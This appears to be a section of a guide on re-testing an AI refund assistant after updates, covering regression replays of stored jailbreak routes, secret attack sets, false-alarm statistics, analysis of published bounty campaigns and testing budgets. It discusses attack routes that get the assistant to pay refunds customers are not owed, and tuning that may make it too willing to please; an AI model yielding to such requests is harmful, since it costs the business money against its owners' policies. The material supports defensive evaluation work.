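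When the shop finds a dangerous route, it must tell the engineers and repair it, even though the route is then no longer secret. The examiner keeps a few variations secret to test the repair. The secret attacks must also stay out of the weekly tuning and the filter's training data, so the shop runs them on a separate copy and deletes the chats afterwards. The vendor still receives the messages, so its contract should forbid training on them.

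These attacks don't stay secret for long, because the testers' contract lets them describe any route after 90 days and a secret attack that succeeds has to go to the engineers. The examiner therefore needs new attacks from each new search. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on adversarial robustness, no fixed collection of attacks is guaranteed to stay valid.

### The order of work

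The shop does the cheapest checks first:

1. It repeats the launch-day identity check on the copy. The configuration problem that kept UK AISI from verifying the last repairs to GPT-5.5 is a good reason to do this before anyone spends money on attacks.
2. It replays the regression set, both the open and the secret attacks.
3. It pays for a fresh search aimed mainly at whatever changed.
4. If the replay or the search produces a route that meets the pass mark, the version fails. The repaired version then gets a full test, because the change had effects that the reviewer didn't foresee.

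A failure at the second step saves the cost of the search. However, frequent replays can cause false alarms. The best route against version 14 got a refund in 11 of 20 trials. If its true success rate is 55% and never changes, each replay still has a 5.5% chance of producing at least 15 refunds. Over 12 weekly replays, the chance of this happening at least once is 49%.

For this route, the shop decides in advance that a score of 15 or more leads to a second set of 20 trials, and that the assistant fails only if the second score is also 15 or more. This cuts the chance of a false alarm to 0.3% per replay, but it also cuts the chance of detecting a route that works 75% of the time from 62% to 38%. The shop accepts this because staff already approve every refund of that kind. For all other routes, one score of 15 or more is enough to fail the assistant.

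Testers first replay each old attack exactly as stored, since changing it would hide whether the original still works. They may then spend up to two hours adapting it, with new wording, a different kind of order or a feature that didn't exist before, but the goal has to stay the same. The shop reports exact, adapted and new attacks separately, because Astra's clean results on exact and adapted attacks would otherwise have made its result on new attacks look better.

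Returning testers save time because they already know a company's policies and safeguards, as OpenAI's outside red teams do after working with it over many launches. But returning testers may also keep overlooking the same things. Four such teams found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, while the company's own searches found new jailbreaks. The comparison is imperfect because the internal searches often used the model's private reasoning, and the outside teams had to show that a jailbreak left the model's abilities largely intact.

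The shop keeps half its testers for a repeat test and replaces the other half, including anyone who brought no new ideas last time. After a change of base model, it hires a mostly new team because knowledge of the old weaknesses is then less useful.

### Whether the newer version is safer

Managers will want to know whether the new version is better than the old one, which takes far more testing than finding a flaw does. In Anthropic's bounty campaigns, which are among the largest published examples, testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first system, 2 in 226,000 to the second, and 1 in 198,000 to the last. The last system's rate was about a quarter of the first's.

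To see how easily luck could produce this, suppose that the first and last systems were equally vulnerable. Each of the 14 vulnerabilities would then have had the same chance of turning up in any query. The last system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries, or 22.2%, so it should have had about three of the 14. The chance that it had one or none is

0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 = 0.030 + 0.119 = 0.149

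If the two systems were equal, a result this favourable to the newer one would therefore occur about 15% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for the other systems, each compared with the first.

| Newer system | Vulnerabilities found | Expected number if the rates were equal | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 2 of 15 | 3.7 | 0.25 |
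| A cheap filter followed by a better one | 5 of 18 | 8.1 | 0.11 |
| A check on internal activity followed by a filter | 1 of 14 | 3.1 | 0.15 |
| All three combined | 8 of 21 | 12.4 | 0.04 |

None of the three newer systems is clearly better than the first on its own at the usual 5% significance level. Their combined results do meet that standard, which is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's newer designs improved on the old one. But an owner deploys only one system, and someone who chooses which results to combine after seeing them can often find a combination that meets the standard.

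The campaigns also differed in ways that this calculation ignores. The last two had new rewards and questions, and the systems protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first campaign, Claude Opus 4 in the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 made little difference because the filters mattered more than the model. If one tester found several of the 13 vulnerabilities using related ideas, the vulnerabilities are not 13 independent pieces of evidence.

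Franco's comparison of Claude versions shows how much such differences can matter. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against the newest, Fable 5.1. The update to Fable 5.1 may have undone the earlier gain. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model, because the original was no longer the strongest available, so some of the rise may be due to the attacker. Running the new attacker on Fable 5 as well would have separated the attacker's effect from the update's.

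### How many findings a comparison needs

Suppose an owner wants an 80% chance of detecting that the rate of vulnerabilities has halved, and at most a 5% chance of announcing an improvement when the rates are equal. Both versions receive the same number of queries. If the rates are equal, the newer version should account for half of all findings. If its rate has halved, it should account for a third. With N findings in total, the two conditions give

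√N × (1/2 − 1/3) = 1.645 × √(1/4) + 0.842 × √(2/9)

So √N is 7.32 and N is about 54, with 36 findings expected from the old version and 18 from the new one. At the first system's rate of 13 findings per 695,000 queries, producing 36 findings takes about 1.9 million queries, and the new version needs the same number of queries. Testers in Anthropic's last campaign sent about 114 queries an hour. At that rate, testing each version would take nearly 17,000 hours and cost $1.7 million at the shop's wages. Detecting a fall of a quarter instead of a half would take about 300 findings in total and 9.2 million queries per version.

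Anthropic's last campaign was unlikely to pass such a test. With 14 findings in total, only a count of zero for the last system would have met the 5% standard. Even if that system's true rate was half the first system's, the chance of zero findings was about 15%.

A small repeat test catches large failures more reliably than moderate ones. If a change opens a route that testers need ten hours to find on average, a 100-hour search will almost certainly find it. But if a change doubles the rate at which testers find routes, from one per 300 hours to one per 150, the chance that a 100-hour search finds anything rises only from 28% to 49%. The search is still slightly more likely than not to miss the deterioration. The shop can therefore report that a repeat test found no reopened or new routes, but not that the new version is safer than the old one, or even as safe.

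### Spending the $15,000

The shop decides to use its reserve on restarting the weekly tuning. It has already run the 12 simulated updates several times, and it picks the final version whose decisions differ most from those of version 14. Call this version 26. The shop also has $9,600 in unspent prize money from the first test, which it keeps for prizes so that the testers' incentives stay almost the same. The $15,000 pays for the work:

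| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Identity check | $300 |
| Replay of the 12 routes that worked at least once, with 20 trials each | $1,200 |
| Replay of the other 148 ideas, with four trials each | $740 |
| Adapting ten old attacks, at two hours each | $2,000 |
| Fresh search by four testers for 25 hours each | $10,000 |
| Screening about 50 new ideas and confirming the best five | $760 |

The tuning may have made the assistant too likely to give customers what they ask for, so the testers spend 70 of the 100 hours on polite, plausible requests for money that the customer isn't owed. They can spend the other 30 however they like.

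If they find nothing that meets the mark, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/100, or one route per 33 hours. That is three times weaker than the first test's bound of one per 100 hours, for a version that has had 12 more rounds of learning from customers. If they find a route, the shop will have spent its reserve, and the prize money won't cover the $35,000 test that a repaired version would need. It would have to keep version 14 and leave the tuning paused until it had at least another $25,000.

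### Counting the first test again

Adding the 300 clean hours on version 14 to the 100 on version 26 gives a valid bound of one route per 133 hours only if the first 300 hours would have gone the same way on version 26.

Sometimes the shop can show that they would. If the only change is a stricter fraud filter, the new version can't pay any refund that the old one would have blocked, so all the earlier hours still count. Other changes affect only some routes. Suppose the shop keeps version 14's model and lets it change delivery addresses, then pays for 80 hours of attacks on the new tool and 20 on everything else. If nobody finds a route, the bounds are:

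- One route per 27 hours for routes that use the tool, based on the 80 new hours.
- One route per 107 hours for all other routes, based on 300 old hours and 20 new ones. This assumes that adding the tool doesn't alter how the assistant handles other requests, and the replay gives some evidence about that.

New weights are the hardest case, because training can alter every answer. The shop might believe that version 26 is much like version 14, but it can't prove it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there was a 50% chance of a route before the first test and that 300 hours had an 80% chance of finding it. At the same rate of discovery, 100 hours have a 42% chance. The shop's confidence that the first result carries over then makes a large difference:

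| Confidence that the first result carries over | Chance that version 26 has a route after a clean 100-hour search |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 15% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 0% | 37% |

For the partial cases, the table assumes that if the first result doesn't carry over, the chance of a route returns to 50% before the new search.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same difficulty. Some use "conservative Bayesian" methods, in which they consider every starting belief that fits the evidence an assessor can defend, then report the least favourable conclusion. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes earlier work that gives a new system some credit when evidence suggests it improves on the one it replaces. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions the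 related case of a system that moves to a new environment after running for some time in another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out, across a collection of such assumptions, the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

By the same principle, the shop should use the 37% and the bound of one route per 33 hours unless it has a specific reason for more confidence. A clean replay and low drift are relevant, but neither shows whether the tuning has opened a route that nobody has tried. The acceptance record for version 26 therefore gives the 100-hour result first and mentions the 300 hours on version 14 separately.

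### How releases use up the reserve

The identity check and the replay cost $2,240 each time, however little the shop has changed. If it divides the reserve among several releases, these fixed costs soon leave almost nothing for a fresh search:

| Repeat tests from one $15,000 reserve | Hours of fresh search in each | Bound if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | One route per 33 hours |
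| 2 | 41 | One route per 14 hours |
| 3 | 22 | One route per 7 hours |
| 6 | 2 | One route per 41 minutes |
| 12 | None | None |

With 12 releases in 90 days, the shop couldn't afford even the replays at these prices. But a program can prepare the orders and check most payments, so the shop could automate the replays and run them every week for little more than the cost of computing. People would still have to do the fresh searches.

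The shop therefore groups its planned changes into one release every 90 days, when the acceptance record expires anyway, and pays for one 100-hour search of the combined version. Urgent repairs go out at once, with a replay and a few hours of attacks on the repaired part. If the search of a combined version finds a route, the engineers won't know which change opened it, so the shop also runs the automated replay after each individual change.

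Four of these tests a year cost $60,000, as much as the shop's whole original budget. A manager who has run out of testing money has a strong reason to decide that the next change isn't material. To remove that temptation, the shop sets its testing budget and release schedule together, and it delays a release if there is no money left for a required test.
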